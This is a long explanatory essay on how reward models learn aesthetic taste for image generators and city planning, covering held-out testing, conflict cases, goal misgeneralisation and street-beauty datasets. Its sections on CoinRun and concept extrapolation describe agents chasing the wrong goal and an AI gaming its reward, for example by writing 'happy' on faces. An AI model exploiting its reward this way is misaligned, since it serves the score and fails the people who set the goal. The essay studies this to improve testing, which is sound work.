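The Van Gogh example counts more against matching people's current taste than against matching human taste altogether. People eventually came to value his paintings, so a system that predicted what they would value on reflection might have recommended them. But people may have needed to live with the paintings, not just reflect on them, before they could appreciate them. In that case, no feedback collected beforehand would have favored them. This possibility is a good reason for a generator to keep making some pictures that its reward model scores only moderately. It is a weaker reason to want a generator whose taste differs from ours, because most pictures that people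 dislike never become loved.

### A default that users can leave

A developer can argue that a popular default style serves most people well and that anyone who wants something else can ask for it. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) accepts that a population has a statistical average preference but objects to imposing it over a user's instructions. On this view, a sunset is a reasonable response to a request for "a beautiful picture" but a bad one to a request for something bleak.

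Users of Krea 2 can move away from its default style by supplying pictures whose style they like, mixing several styles, adjusting the strength of each, and choosing how much a batch of pictures should vary (Krea, 2026). Supplying pictures is especially useful for people who recognise a style but can't name it.

Letting users request other styles preserves variety only if the generator can still make them. Training that penalises bleak pictures even when someone requests one leaves that person unable to get one. Users also have to know that they want something else, and nobody could have asked for a Van Gogh before seeing one. If most people keep the default style, the pictures everyone sees may grow more alike. Annotators who favour the familiar would then favour the default even more, though none of these studies measured such a feedback loop.

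A default can also include several styles. In the earlier example, two groups each rated one picture 9 and the other group's favourite 2, while both rated a bland picture 6. If a generator answers every request with two bland pictures, the average rating is 6. If it offers both favourites, the bold photograph and the sparse drawing, the average falls to 5.5, but every user gets a picture they rate 9 and can ignore the other. A reward model that scores pictures one at a time would favour the bland pair.

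## Testing whether the concept holds in unfamiliar cases

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, which are comparisons they collected with the training data but did not train on. A high score on these pairs is weak evidence that the model learned what people value, because the pairs contain the same coincidences as the training data, such as many of the beautiful pictures being sunsets.

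### The limits of held-out accuracy

*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, retells an old and probably untrue story about training a vision system to detect tanks. A Pentagon team photographs tanks among trees on sunny days and trees without tanks on overcast days. It locks half of the photographs in a vault and trains the system on the rest. A system that had learned only to recognise sunshine would pass a test on the photographs in the vault, because those also show tanks only on sunny days.

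Coincidences in real data are rarely perfect, but they can hide just as much. Suppose people prefer the brighter picture in 95% of pairs. A rule that sees only brightness then scores 95% on held-out pairs. On conflict cases, where people prefer the darker picture, it scores 0%. Held-out accuracy mixes the two kinds of pair:

held-out accuracy = 0.95 × accuracy on ordinary pairs + 0.05 × accuracy on conflict cases

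A much better model can get the same result:

| | Ordinary pairs | Conflict cases | Held-out pairs | An equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness rule | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Better model | 96% | 76% | 95% | 86% |

A set of 1,000 held-out pairs would contain about 50 conflict cases, in which people preferred the darker image, so a developer who suspects that the model relies on brightness can score those separately without collecting more data. To find other features the model might rely on, the developer can measure simple ones, such as colour saturation, sharpness or the length of a story, and count how often the preferred item has more of each, as the researchers did with length in the Reddit stories. This check cannot find a feature that nobody thought to measure. If the preferred item always had more of a feature, the held-out data contain no conflict cases for it, and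 the developer has to make some.

### A test in six steps

A fuller test uses pairs that are gradually less like the training data. At each step, people who did not supply that data judge the new pairs.

1. **New subjects.** Keep the style the same and change what the pictures show. A model that learned from landscapes and portraits could face kitchens and bridges. If it fails, it probably learned which things people like to look at, and not what makes a picture of them good.
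2. **New styles.** Show familiar subjects in styles that the training data lacked, such as ink drawings or deliberately blurred photographs. A failure suggests that the model treats one style as the standard for all pictures, as the LAION predictor seems to do with recognisable scenes in flat pictures.
3. **New makers.** Use work by photographers, designers or generators that the training data did not include. A model that fails may have learned to recognise particular makers' habits, such as one generator's glossy finish, and to treat them as signs of quality.
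4. **Conflict cases.** For each feature that accompanied people's choices in training, collect pairs in which people prefer the picture with less of it. Accuracy well below 50% means that the model follows the feature. Accuracy near 50% may mean that it gives the feature and the real value similar weight, or that it is guessing.
5. **Changes to one feature.** Edit a picture so that only its brightness changes, or the colour of one object, and ask people to compare the versions. If the score changes and people see no difference in quality, the model relies too much on that feature. If people think the edit ruined the picture and the score barely moves, the model is missing something they care about.
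6. **The generator's highest-scoring pictures.** Train the generator, then have people compare its highest-scoring pictures with its ordinary ones. If the reward model passed the other steps and fails here, its errors lie in pictures that only training against it brings out. The developer then needs comparisons of those pictures.

The conflict cases should use familiar subjects and styles at first. If the model misjudges a dark ink drawing of a bridge by an unknown artist, the cause could be the subject, the style, the artist or the darkness.

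People may agree less about new material, which lowers the highest accuracy any model could reach, so lower accuracy on it doesn't always mean the model is flawed.

Conflict cases need a second round of judging. Suppose ten people judge each pair, and the developer keeps those in which at least eight prefer the darker picture. Ten people choosing at random would produce that result about 5% of the time, so some pairs will be kept by chance. The developer can remove these by having a new group judge the kept pairs.

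Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues point out in *Bias at the End of the Score* that developers use reward models to filter training data, train generators, evaluate them and screen their output. If developers use the same reward model for all four, only human judges are likely to catch its mistakes.

### Asking for an unattractive picture

Most people who ask for a picture want an attractive one, so the picture that suits the request is usually also the more attractive. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated the two in the position paper *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*:

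1. They took 300 ordinary captions from a standard collection of photographs.
2. An AI model, Qwen3-VL, rewrote each caption to ask for qualities that guidelines for rating pictures treat as bad, such as poor lighting or blur.
3. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one.
4. Qwen3-VL judged which picture fitted the rewritten request better, and the reward models scored both pictures against that request.

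One rewritten request asked for a dimly lit street with a barely visible red double-decker bus, in a mood of loneliness and anxiety. HPSv3 scored the picture made for that request 11.89 and the ordinary picture of a bus 14.56. The table shows how often several models rated the picture that fitted the request higher.

| Model | Better match chosen |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% |
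| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP-L and CLIP-L learned to match images with text and were not trained on people's preferences. Their high scores suggest that the requests were not too complicated for a model to follow.

The same AI model wrote the requests and supplied the answers treated as correct, so these may have been biased towards the faults it considered when writing the requests. Guo and colleagues compared its judgements with people's and found strong agreement, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. BLIP-L and CLIP-L, which had no part in writing the requests, also matched its judgements in more than 90% of cases.

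HPSv3's result would still be poor after correcting for the judge's errors. If a fraction *e* of the answers is wrong, HPSv3's true accuracy is at most 38.1% + *e*. Even if GPT-5-Chat was right every time it disagreed with Qwen3-VL, and every correction favoured HPSv3, HPSv3's accuracy would be only 52.8%, about the same as guessing. BLIP-L's figure is more doubtful, because pairs that Qwen3-VL could easily tell apart may also have been easy for BLIP-L.

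One could object that HPSv3 worked as intended, because its annotators chose the pictures they preferred, not simply the closest match to the request. Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their developers intended, but object to that aim. A fairer test of HPSv3 would be to show people the request and both pictures and ask which they prefer. HPSv3 would have predicted their preference correctly if most chose the cheerful bus, and incorrectly if most chose the lonely street.

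The objection holds when HPSv3 is used to measure general appeal, but not when it is the main reward for a generator that takes requests, because someone who asks for a lonely street has said what they want. The harm is visible in DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux Dev further trained to score well on an earlier HPS model and to match requests. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made for the rewritten request fitted that request no better than the picture it made for the plain caption. Training for general appeal does not always do this much damage. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on another preference score, PickScore, showed no detectable fall in how often it followed the unusual requests.

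The study tests how well models follow requests more directly than it tests taste. Some of its requests are for random noise and smudged, broken objects, and a model can pick out the smudged picture without knowing anything about art. BLIP-L would not make a good judge of beauty either. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give unfairly low scores to richly detailed pictures of high aesthetic quality. A generator therefore needs separate rewards for following the request and for beauty, as Krea 2 has.

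### Changing only the face

Guo and colleagues also generated pictures of happy people, then used an image editor to make the same people sad, angry or afraid while leaving everything else unchanged. HPSv3 consistently scored the happy versions higher, even when the request described a negative emotion.

This is stronger evidence of a specific fault than the rewritten captions, which changed several things at once. An image editor may still alter more than the face, but those changes would have to spoil the pictures consistently to produce this result. The same bias appeared in image generators. Given 30 descriptions that were neutral except for one emotion word, DanceFlux reliably produced happy faces when asked but failed at most of the negative emotions. Flux Krea and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large followed the negative requests much better.

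The study's results for real art are harder to interpret because HPSv3's scores for pictures with different descriptions may not be comparable, as with the pictures of cats and cathedrals. About 10,000 paintings received an average score of 5.86, and Munch's *The Scream* received 5.23, while AI-generated pictures meant to look attractive can reach 10 to 15. A better test would pair each painting with a glossy AI picture of the same scene and compare the model's choice with people's.

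### The coin at the end of the level

A reward model can learn the wrong feature from people's choices, and a generator can make a similar mistake even if its reward is perfectly accurate. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and only touching it earned a reward.

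The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the reward in training.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it stays competent in a new situation but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. The distinction matters for pictures because a generator that has learned the wrong idea of beauty can still produce sharp, well-lit, technically perfect images, and that competence can hide the mistake.

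They expect agents to pick up a wrong goal when it goes along with the right one in training and is easier to learn. It may depend on simpler features, or offer more frequent signs of progress. Three variations show other forms of the problem:

- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese moved, the agent still went to the corner.
- An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.
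- An agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its rewards.

The yellow gem example is the closest to the problem of learning a taste. Training didn't settle whether colour or shape mattered, so either choice was consistent with the agent's evidence. Similarly, a person who has only ever praised yellow lines hasn't shown whether they like the colour or the shape.

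More varied training helps, sometimes in surprisingly small amounts. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

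A few conflict cases might therefore help a reward model a lot too, but comparisons of pictures are noisier than the coin example. If people prefer the darker picture in 5% of pairs, the model has some evidence that brightness isn't all that matters. But if annotators also click the wrong picture in 5% of pairs, the model may treat the real exceptions as mistakes. Having several people confirm each conflict case would make the exceptions easier to learn from.

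### Examples that fit two concepts

A learner could also notice for itself that its examples are ambiguous and ask for clarification. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the theorem about inferring goals from behaviour, has promoted a simple test of this ability. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes images of faces, each with a word written on it. In the labelled set, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD". A second, unlabelled set contains all four combinations of face and word.

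A learner that sees only the labelled set could learn to detect smiles or to read the text, and either method would classify every labelled example correctly. The unlabelled set reveals the ambiguity because it includes smiling faces marked "SAD", on which the two methods disagree. The learner is supposed to find both concepts and then ask a person which one is meant.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong describes a version in which the AI can also change the writing on its images. If its reward depended on the word, it could earn it by writing "happy" on any face. An image generator could exploit its reward model in the same way, because it controls every feature that the model might reward in place of beauty.

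*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the coin game. The system, ACE, used 50 new levels, without receiving any reward in them, to generate two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then pick the correct goal from two pictures, each showing success at one of the goals. The agent trained further in the new kind of level, with the chosen goal as its reward, before a test on 50,000 levels.

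| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.7% |

In the first row, the ordinary agent succeeded 59.1% of the time, but an agent that simply kept moving right did almost as well. The ordinary agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had partly learned to seek the coin. Tests of beauty need the same comparison. If a reward model gets 70% of pairs right in an unfamiliar style, the developer should check how many a brightness rule gets right.

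Armstrong and colleagues' claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. ACE practised in the new kind of level and the ordinary agent did not, so practice may account for part of the gain. The method is also proprietary, and the result comes from a single game. Training an agent on the true reward in the new levels would show how many of the remaining misses occur because the levels are hard.

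A single answer was enough because there were only two candidate explanations. Fifteen explanations fitted the architect's ten courtyards, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining candidates, so she would have to answer at least four questions. The right explanation must also be among the learner's candidates. If she cares about how the walls and the light go together, but every candidate is about age or planting, her answers will only lead the learner to whichever wrong explanation fits them best.

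Christiano and colleagues' backflip system also showed people pairs on which its reward models disagreed. But those models all learned in much the same way, so they could all make the same mistake, and their disagreements wouldn't reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues describe methods that train models to rely on different features, so that one detects smiles and another reads text. For pictures, a developer could train several reward models that all fit the existing comparisons, train them to disagree about new pictures, and show people the pairs on which the models disagree most. Those pairs would be good candidates for conflict cases.

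### Beauty without lessons

Some researchers argue that neural networks acquire something like aesthetic judgement without anyone teaching it to them. If they are right, a reward model might need only a few comparisons to find a concept that the network already has, and it might be less likely to learn a feature that only happens to correlate with beauty in the training examples.

In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) compared how different networks organise pictures by measuring how many of a picture's nearest neighbours two networks share. A picture's neighbours in a network are those it represents with the most similar lists of numbers. If two networks share three of a picture's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap is 30%. The networks had learned from different data in different ways, and one, VICReg, had learned from images alone, with no captions or ratings.

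The networks agreed more about photographs that people had rated as beautiful than about those rated as ugly or middling. Rusnak found that the beautiful photographs were no more similar to a standard collection of training images than the others were, so familiarity probably was not the cause. The difference also remained when each set contained no more than one picture of any kind of subject, and when the test included mostly Asian artworks rated by Chinese people. Rusnak concludes that beauty has a basis in the world and is not only a social convention.

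This regularity is real, but it doesn't show that the networks can judge beauty. Two networks may both represent two beautiful photographs of a harbour as similar without representing either as beautiful. People may also give higher ratings to photographs with a clear subject and little clutter, which would be easier for any network to organise consistently. Human taste also influenced what the networks learned from, because, as Rusnak points out, people choose which photographs to take and share partly by how good they look.

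In *The Spontaneous Emergence of "A Sense of Beauty" in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a network with random connections that had not been trained on any images. They generated 150 faces of Asian women and altered each in steps along a direction associated with beauty in labelled examples. In the network's last convolutional layer, 2.4% of the units responded differently to different levels of beauty, compared with 1.39% in the same kind of network trained to recognise objects. Petrova (2026) brought the study to a wider audience that September in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*.

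The headline goes far beyond what the experiment supports. About 1% of units would pass the statistical test by chance, so the 2.4% that passed is a modest excess. A random network also responds to almost any consistent change in a picture, and making a face more beautiful changes its shape and texture. Altering the same faces by age would probably also produce "age-selective" units.

This experiment also relied on human judgement. Labelled examples determined how the faces changed, and Shu and colleagues used the known beauty levels to train a simple classifier to pick the more beautiful of two faces from the units' responses. It did better than a classifier working from raw pixels and also worked to some extent on photographs of real people. But it could not predict which of two faces people preferred when both were at the same level. The units therefore seem to carry information about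 the particular change the researchers made, but not about whatever else makes one face more attractive than another.

López and Triesch (2025), in *Humans and variational autoencoders agree*, explain more plausibly how some preferences could arise without ratings. They trained a network on photographs of faces, and the results matched people's judgments that average and feminine faces are more attractive. A network that learns to summarise faces has to learn what a typical face is like, so it can measure averageness with almost no extra training. That could explain part of people's shared taste in faces, but it is less useful for explaining their taste in abstract paintings.

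### What the network contains and what the score uses

Even if a network contains a perfect concept of beauty, training may not select it. Suppose a network measures both the brightness of a picture and the quality of its composition. A simple reward model adds the two measures together, and training on comparisons sets their weights, starting from zero. In every training pair, the preferred picture is 3 units brighter and 1 unit better composed. Each training step then raises the weights in proportion to those differences, so the model ends up with a multiple of:

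score = 3 × brightness + 1 × composition

A model might rank every training pair correctly by giving pictures 3 points per unit of brightness and 1 point per unit of composition quality. If a new picture is 1 unit darker than its rival but 2 units better composed, it loses 3 points for brightness and gains only 2 for composition, so the model scores the worse picture higher. The model measures composition correctly, but training gave that measure too little weight.

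Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. Several of the reward models they tested, though not HPSv3, were built from BLIP or CLIP. Most of these were worse than the original models at picking the picture that fitted an unusual request. Training on preferences had apparently taught them to rely less on an ability they started with.

To find out what the score uses, a developer can present conflict cases to the unchanged reward model. To find out what the network contains, the developer can keep the network fixed, train a new set of weights on some of the conflict cases, and test those weights on the others. The new weights must also work on ordinary pairs, or they may have learned only to prefer dark pictures.

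If the reward model fails but the new weights succeed, the network contained the information and the reward model hadn't learned to use it. Adding conflict cases to the training data is then a promising remedy, and the result with 2% random coins suggests that it may not take many. If the new weights also fail, the network may not represent what people are responding to, and the developer probably needs a different network or more detailed input.

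## Teaching a system what makes a street beautiful

A badly designed street may stand for a century, and everyone who lives there has to look at it. A city that wants to use a trained model in planning therefore needs good evidence that the model has learned what residents find beautiful. Many existing models learned from one collection of photographs, Place Pulse 2.0.

### Place Pulse

Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) built the collection through an online game, which they describe in *Deep Learning the City*. Volunteers saw two Google Street View pictures and chose which place looked more beautiful, or safer, livelier, wealthier, more boring or more depressing. Between 2013 and 2016, 81,630 people made about 1.17 million comparisons of 110,988 pictures from 56 cities.

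Only 166,823 of the comparisons were about beauty, roughly three per picture. That is too few to rank the pictures directly with TrueSkill, a rating system designed for games, which needs at least 24 comparisons per item to give stable scores. Dubey and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict people's choices from the pictures. The network scores each picture much as a Bradley–Terry reward model does, but it is trained with a slightly different loss.

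To score a new street, the network compares its picture with 30 others chosen at random and predicts which of each pair is more beautiful. TrueSkill then turns these results into a score. Anyone with enough street pictures can use this method to map the predicted beauty of a whole city without surveying its residents.

On held-out pairs, the network picked the more beautiful place 70.2% of the time, but a network trained only on answers about safety did so 66.3% of the time. The predicted scores for safety and beauty were closely related, with an *R*² of 0.83, where 1 would mean that either score determined the other. Much of what the beauty network learned may therefore be a general sense of which places look pleasant. Separating beauty from safety would require comparisons where the two conflict, such as a beautiful old alley that looks less safe than a wide, well-lit road.

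The early tests of transfer between cities also used judgments of safety rather than beauty. An older version of Place Pulse covered only New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg. Dubey and colleagues trained three networks on its 73,806 safety comparisons, then trained them again on the same number from the newer version, which covers 56 cities. They tested both sets of networks on the newer version. The wider range of cities raised the three networks' accuracy by 2.1, 5.3 and 0.1 percentage points. Using all the newer training data raised the best network's accuracy from 64.2% to 73.5%, so for that network the amount of data mattered far more than the variety of cities.

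Dubey and colleagues also mapped six cities missing from the training data, including Durban, Seoul and Buenos Aires. They had no human answers for these cities, so they judged by eye that the scores seemed reasonable. That is weak evidence, because people who know what a map is supposed to show can easily find it plausible.

Researchers still apply models far from the places they were trained on. *Cross-View Urban Sensing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mapped the pleasantness of streets in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Manila from satellite data. Its "ground truth" came from a model trained on 331 people's ratings of pictures of Amsterdam. The new network reproduced that model's scores well, with a median *R*² of 0.76 across the cities and qualities it covered. But this measures only agreement with the Amsterdam model, so even a perfect copy would reproduce any errors that model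 makes on streets in Manila.

### A thousand people in five countries

The Place Pulse team did not record volunteers' ages, genders or backgrounds, because the smaller, older version had shown no sign that these mattered. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, collected this information for a new dataset, SPECS. They recruited 200 people in each of five places: Santiago, the Amsterdam area, Nigeria, Singapore, and San Francisco and Santa Clara in California. The participants compared 400 street pictures, 80 each from Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco, without being told which city each one showed.

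Each person judged five pairs on each of ten questions. Six of the questions came from Place Pulse, and the other four were about which place looked greener, which looked better for walking, which looked better for cycling, and which they would rather live near. People also filled in a short personality questionnaire. The table shows where Quintana and colleagues found differences between groups.

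| Characteristic | Questions on which groups differed |
|---|---|
| Gender | Safety (all countries together), living nearby (US), cycling (Nigeria) |
| Age | Cycling (Netherlands) |
| Income | Safety (US) |
| Education | Safety (US) |
| Race or ethnicity | Liveliness (US) |
| Extraversion | Liveliness (Nigeria), beauty (US) |
| Agreeableness | Greenery (Singapore) |
| Conscientiousness | Safety (US), walking (all countries together) |
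| Neuroticism | Wealth (Singapore) |
| Openness | Boredom (Nigeria) |

Only one of these differences concerns beauty, and chance could explain many of the others. With ten characteristics, ten questions and six samples (each country and all countries combined), there are 600 possible tests. Even if half of them were ruled out because the groups were too small, about 15 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Quintana and colleagues report 15 differences, eight between demographic groups and seven related to personality.

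Their method could also miss large differences in taste. They gave each picture a score from 0 to 10, based on how often it won and on which pictures it met:

score = (10/3) × (*W* + average *W* of the pictures it beat − average *L* of the pictures that beat it + 1)

*W* is the share of a picture's comparisons that it won, and *L* is the share it lost. Suppose a picture won 60% of its comparisons. On average, the pictures it beat won 45% of their comparisons, and the pictures that beat it lost 40% of theirs. Its score is then (10/3) × (0.60 + 0.45 − 0.40 + 1) = 5.5.

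When one picture wins a comparison, the other loses, so a group's average score stays close to 5 whatever its members like, or slightly lower if they often call pairs equal. If one group loved canals and hated towers while another felt the reverse, both would still average about 5. Quintana and colleagues compared those averages and found no differences on beauty, which is weak evidence that the groups liked the same streets. Comparing the groups' scores for each picture would show whether they did, and the dataset is public.

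### Residents and outsiders

Participants in Santiago rated their own city 0.48 standard deviations less beautiful than the other four cities. Participants in Nigeria rated Abuja 0.39 lower than the other cities, and those in Singapore rated Singapore 0.18 lower. Participants around Amsterdam rated their own city more beautiful than the others. Most participants had lived in their city for more than five years.

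Quintana and colleagues suggest that people compare unfamiliar streets with what they are used to at home. A Dutch cyclist, for example, may expect good cycle paths and mark down streets without them. This is plausible, but the figures compare residents' ratings of their own city with the same residents' ratings of other cities, so they do not show that residents see their city differently from outsiders. If outsiders also rated Santiago 0.40 lower than the other cities, only 0.08 of the gap would be specific to its residents. Amsterdam had the highest median for beauty across all participants, so its residents may simply have agreed with everyone else.

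### The 70% gap

Quintana and colleagues also scored the 400 pictures with a model trained on Place Pulse. Its median beauty score was 70% higher than the median human score. It also gave higher scores than people did for safety, liveliness and wealth, and lower scores for boredom. The researchers conclude that models trained on global data give overly optimistic scores and need local data.

The gap in beauty could arise even if the model ranked every pair of streets the way people do. The human scores average about 5 for any set of pictures, because each score is relative to the other pictures in the set. The model was trained on the top and bottom 5% of Place Pulse pictures, and its score is ten times the probability that a new picture belongs with the top group, so its average need not be near 5.

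If people compared 400 pictures of the world's loveliest squares with one another, the resulting scores would still average about 5, while a good model might give nearly all the pictures a 9. By this method, the model would appear to overestimate their beauty by 80%.

The SPECS pictures were probably better than the average Place Pulse picture. Quintana and colleagues chose sharp daytime pictures in clear weather, mostly from city centres, and left out views that showed little besides road or wall. Place Pulse took its pictures from points spread evenly across whole cities. A model that scored the SPECS pictures higher than typical Place Pulse ones might therefore have been right.

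The medians don't show how much of the 70% comes from the scale, the choice of pictures or real mistakes. A fairer test would count how often the model picked the same street as people did in the original pairs. To check whether the model was also too optimistic, researchers could mix a few hundred ordinary Place Pulse pictures into the set, have people judge them all together, and see whether people also placed the SPECS pictures near the top. This gap is a poor reason to collect local training data, though doing so may still be worthwhile.

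### What a photograph leaves out

A model could predict people's choices between photographs perfectly and still misjudge the streets themselves. Malekzadeh, Willberg and colleagues tested this in Helsinki in *Do Street View Imagery and Public Participation GIS align* (2025). Twenty-four people, mostly university students and staff, rated 1,967 street pictures for visual appeal. The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from how much of each picture was plants, road, buildings, sky and other features. They then compared the model's scores with places that residents had marked on a map in a city survey as good or bad for walking.

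The model gave above-average scores to 67% of the places that residents found attractive and below-average scores to 77% of the unattractive ones. Guessing would give about 50%. When scores also had to be at least one standard deviation from the average, the figures fell to 27% and 29%, but guessing would then give only about 16%, assuming a normal distribution.

The comparison left out many of the places that residents liked. Residents had marked 1,193 good places for walking and 835 poor ones, but only 517 of the good places and 685 of the poor ones had enough street pictures nearby. Google's cars do not drive along most park paths. A city that judged its beauty from street pictures would therefore leave out many of the places its residents like best and keep most of those they dislike.

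The model and the residents disagreed more often where there was more noise, heavier or faster traffic, or more people. The model gave high scores to some busy transport hubs because their pictures contained plants and people, but residents had marked them as unattractive. It gave low scores to some open places with little greenery that residents liked. Both kinds of place would make good conflict cases.

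Missing sound and movement cannot explain all the disagreement. The raters judged visual appeal, while the residents judged how good places were for walking. The model also counted both a carved stone front and a blank concrete wall as "building". Asking residents to rate photographs of the places they had marked would show how much the photographs leave out and how much the model misses.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested how the people and vehicles on a street, which change from minute to minute, affect its ratings. They used an AI image editor to remove them from 720 pictures of streets in Dongguan, China. Forty people rated both versions from 1 to 5, at least three days apart. Without people and vehicles, the average rating for vibrancy fell from 2.93 to 2.56, but the rating for beauty rose from 2.59 to 2.74.

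The experiment removed people and vehicles together, so it doesn't show which of them made the streets less beautiful. Vehicles are the more likely cause, because they covered about 44 times as much of the image as people did in the full set of Dongguan pictures. If vehicles are the cause, a model trained on beauty alone might learn to prefer empty streets when residents only dislike parked cars. The raters were also mostly young people studying or working in geography, and others might react differently.

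The season also affects how a street looks in a photograph. Most of the Helsinki pictures showed summer or autumn, when trees hide a good deal, and a street that depends on them may look bleak in February. How people use a place and what they remember about it are harder to photograph. *Urban Visual Intelligence* (2023) points out that locals often meet deep in the alleys of old neighbourhoods, even though these alleys look unappealing. A stranger shown a picture of one can't know that local children learned to ride bicycles there.

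Photographs do capture broad impressions. *Automatic Extraction of Urban Outdoor Perception from Geolocated Free-Texts* (2020) compared Place Pulse with opinions taken from texts people wrote about places, and found few differences in where the positive and negative areas were. But the comparison counted beautiful, wealthy and safe-looking places all as positive, so it cannot show whether the two sources agreed about beauty.

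### From scoring streets to changing them

A planner needs to know what to change, and a score does not say. Joglekar, Quercia and colleagues (2020), in *FaceLift*, tried to fill this gap with a system that turns a picture of an ugly street into a more beautiful one:

1. A network learns to sort about 20,000 Place Pulse scenes, plus extra views of the same places, into beautiful and ugly.
2. A generator alters a picture of an ugly street until the network rates it as beautiful.
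3. The altered picture looks unreal, so the system searches its collection for the real photograph that most resembles it.
4. Other software compares this photograph with the original and lists what differs, such as more trees or less road.

In a test with 200 scenes, half made more beautiful and half made uglier, people picked the version that was supposed to be more beautiful 77.5% of the time. The originals came from the top and bottom tenths of the collection, so almost any other photograph would tend to look worse than one from the top tenth and better than one from the bottom. Joglekar and colleagues did not compare their system with choosing photographs at random, so it is unclear how much the search for beauty added.

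The resulting image also shows a different place. Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge that some suggestions moved buildings or widened roads, and others changed the season or the weather. The beautified scenes had 32% more tree pixels, a finding a council could act on. But if the council used the system to score every proposal, designers would soon learn that trees raise the score. They could then hide a dull building behind a row of trees, which would be a simple case of over-optimisation.

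*Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that leaves beauty out of the reward. The system decides where to put schools, clinics, shops, offices, parks and roads, and its reward comes from three formulas. These measure how many kinds of service residents can reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle, how much of the area is served by parks and green spaces, and how dense and well connected the roads are.

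Here the formulas mostly measure what the planner wants, because it is easy to check whether a clinic is within 15 minutes. The system's plans scored more than 48% higher than human experts' plans on these measures. In a proposed workflow, people sketch the concept and the system works out the layout. Plans made this way also did better than fully human ones in a blind test with 100 designers.

The greenery formula would give the same score to a beautiful park and a flat lawn of the same size and location, even though people find grass alone much less scenic than trees. Someone else therefore has to make a park beautiful once the planner has chosen where it should go.

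### Design systems that learn from residents

In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to depict Montréal using the choices of people who live there. They worked with 30 community organisations over two years. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive and reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Beauty is not on the list, perhaps because the workshops asked about inclusion.

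Eighteen people then compared AI-generated pictures of public spaces, moving a slider towards the better one on three criteria at a time. The researchers used 35,510 of these comparisons to train Stable Diffusion XL by direct preference optimisation. In a later test, residents preferred the trained generator's picture about 700 times, preferred the original generator's about 300 times, and chose neither about 1,100 times.

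The trained generator won 70% of the comparisons that had a winner, but only a third of all comparisons. When there was no winner, residents may have found the pictures equally good, or the pictures may not have shown what residents needed to see. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work, mentions that some criteria depend on things the generated pictures do not show consistently. For example, it is hard to tell from a picture whether a square welcomes people of every faith.

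The training also discarded most of what made the data unusual. The website picked three of the six criteria at random, and *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) explains that the researchers took a majority vote over those three to get a single winner for each pair, and dropped neutral answers. Suppose one square is better on accessibility, safety and comfort, and another is better on the other three. Each would win half the time, depending on which criteria were picked. A separate reward model for each criterion would keep that conflict visible, and residents could then argue about whether comfort matters more than diversity.

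### Design codes and the word "beautiful"

Planners had ways of asking for beauty long before reward models existed. One is the design code, which sets specific requirements for new buildings in an area, such as height, distance from the pavement, materials and the spacing of street trees. A developer can check a drawing against the code before submitting it, and a neighbour can point to the rule that a building breaks, but neither can do this with a score from a neural network.

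England also tried asking for beauty explicitly. The government set up the Building Better, Building Beautiful Commission in 2018, and in 2020 the commission recommended that the planning system ask for beauty and refuse ugliness. In 2021 the government added beauty to the National Planning Policy Framework, which guides planning decisions in England, and told local authorities to prepare design guides or codes. In December 2023 it also put "beautiful" in the title of the framework's chapter on design.

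The government elected in July 2024 proposed within weeks to remove the 2023 additions. It argued that the word was subjective and hard to define, and could lead to inconsistent decisions. That December, the chapter's title reverted to "Achieving well-designed places". The framework kept its provisions for design guides and codes.

Removing the word was reasonable if planners had no agreed way to decide whether a building was beautiful, because a developer could not know in advance what would pass. But planners still have to decide what counts as well designed, and that also involves taste. A code reduces the number of such decisions, but some remain. Sibley's point about plain features also applies to codes. A code can forbid a blank wall along a shopping street, but a row of houses can meet every requirement and still be dreary.

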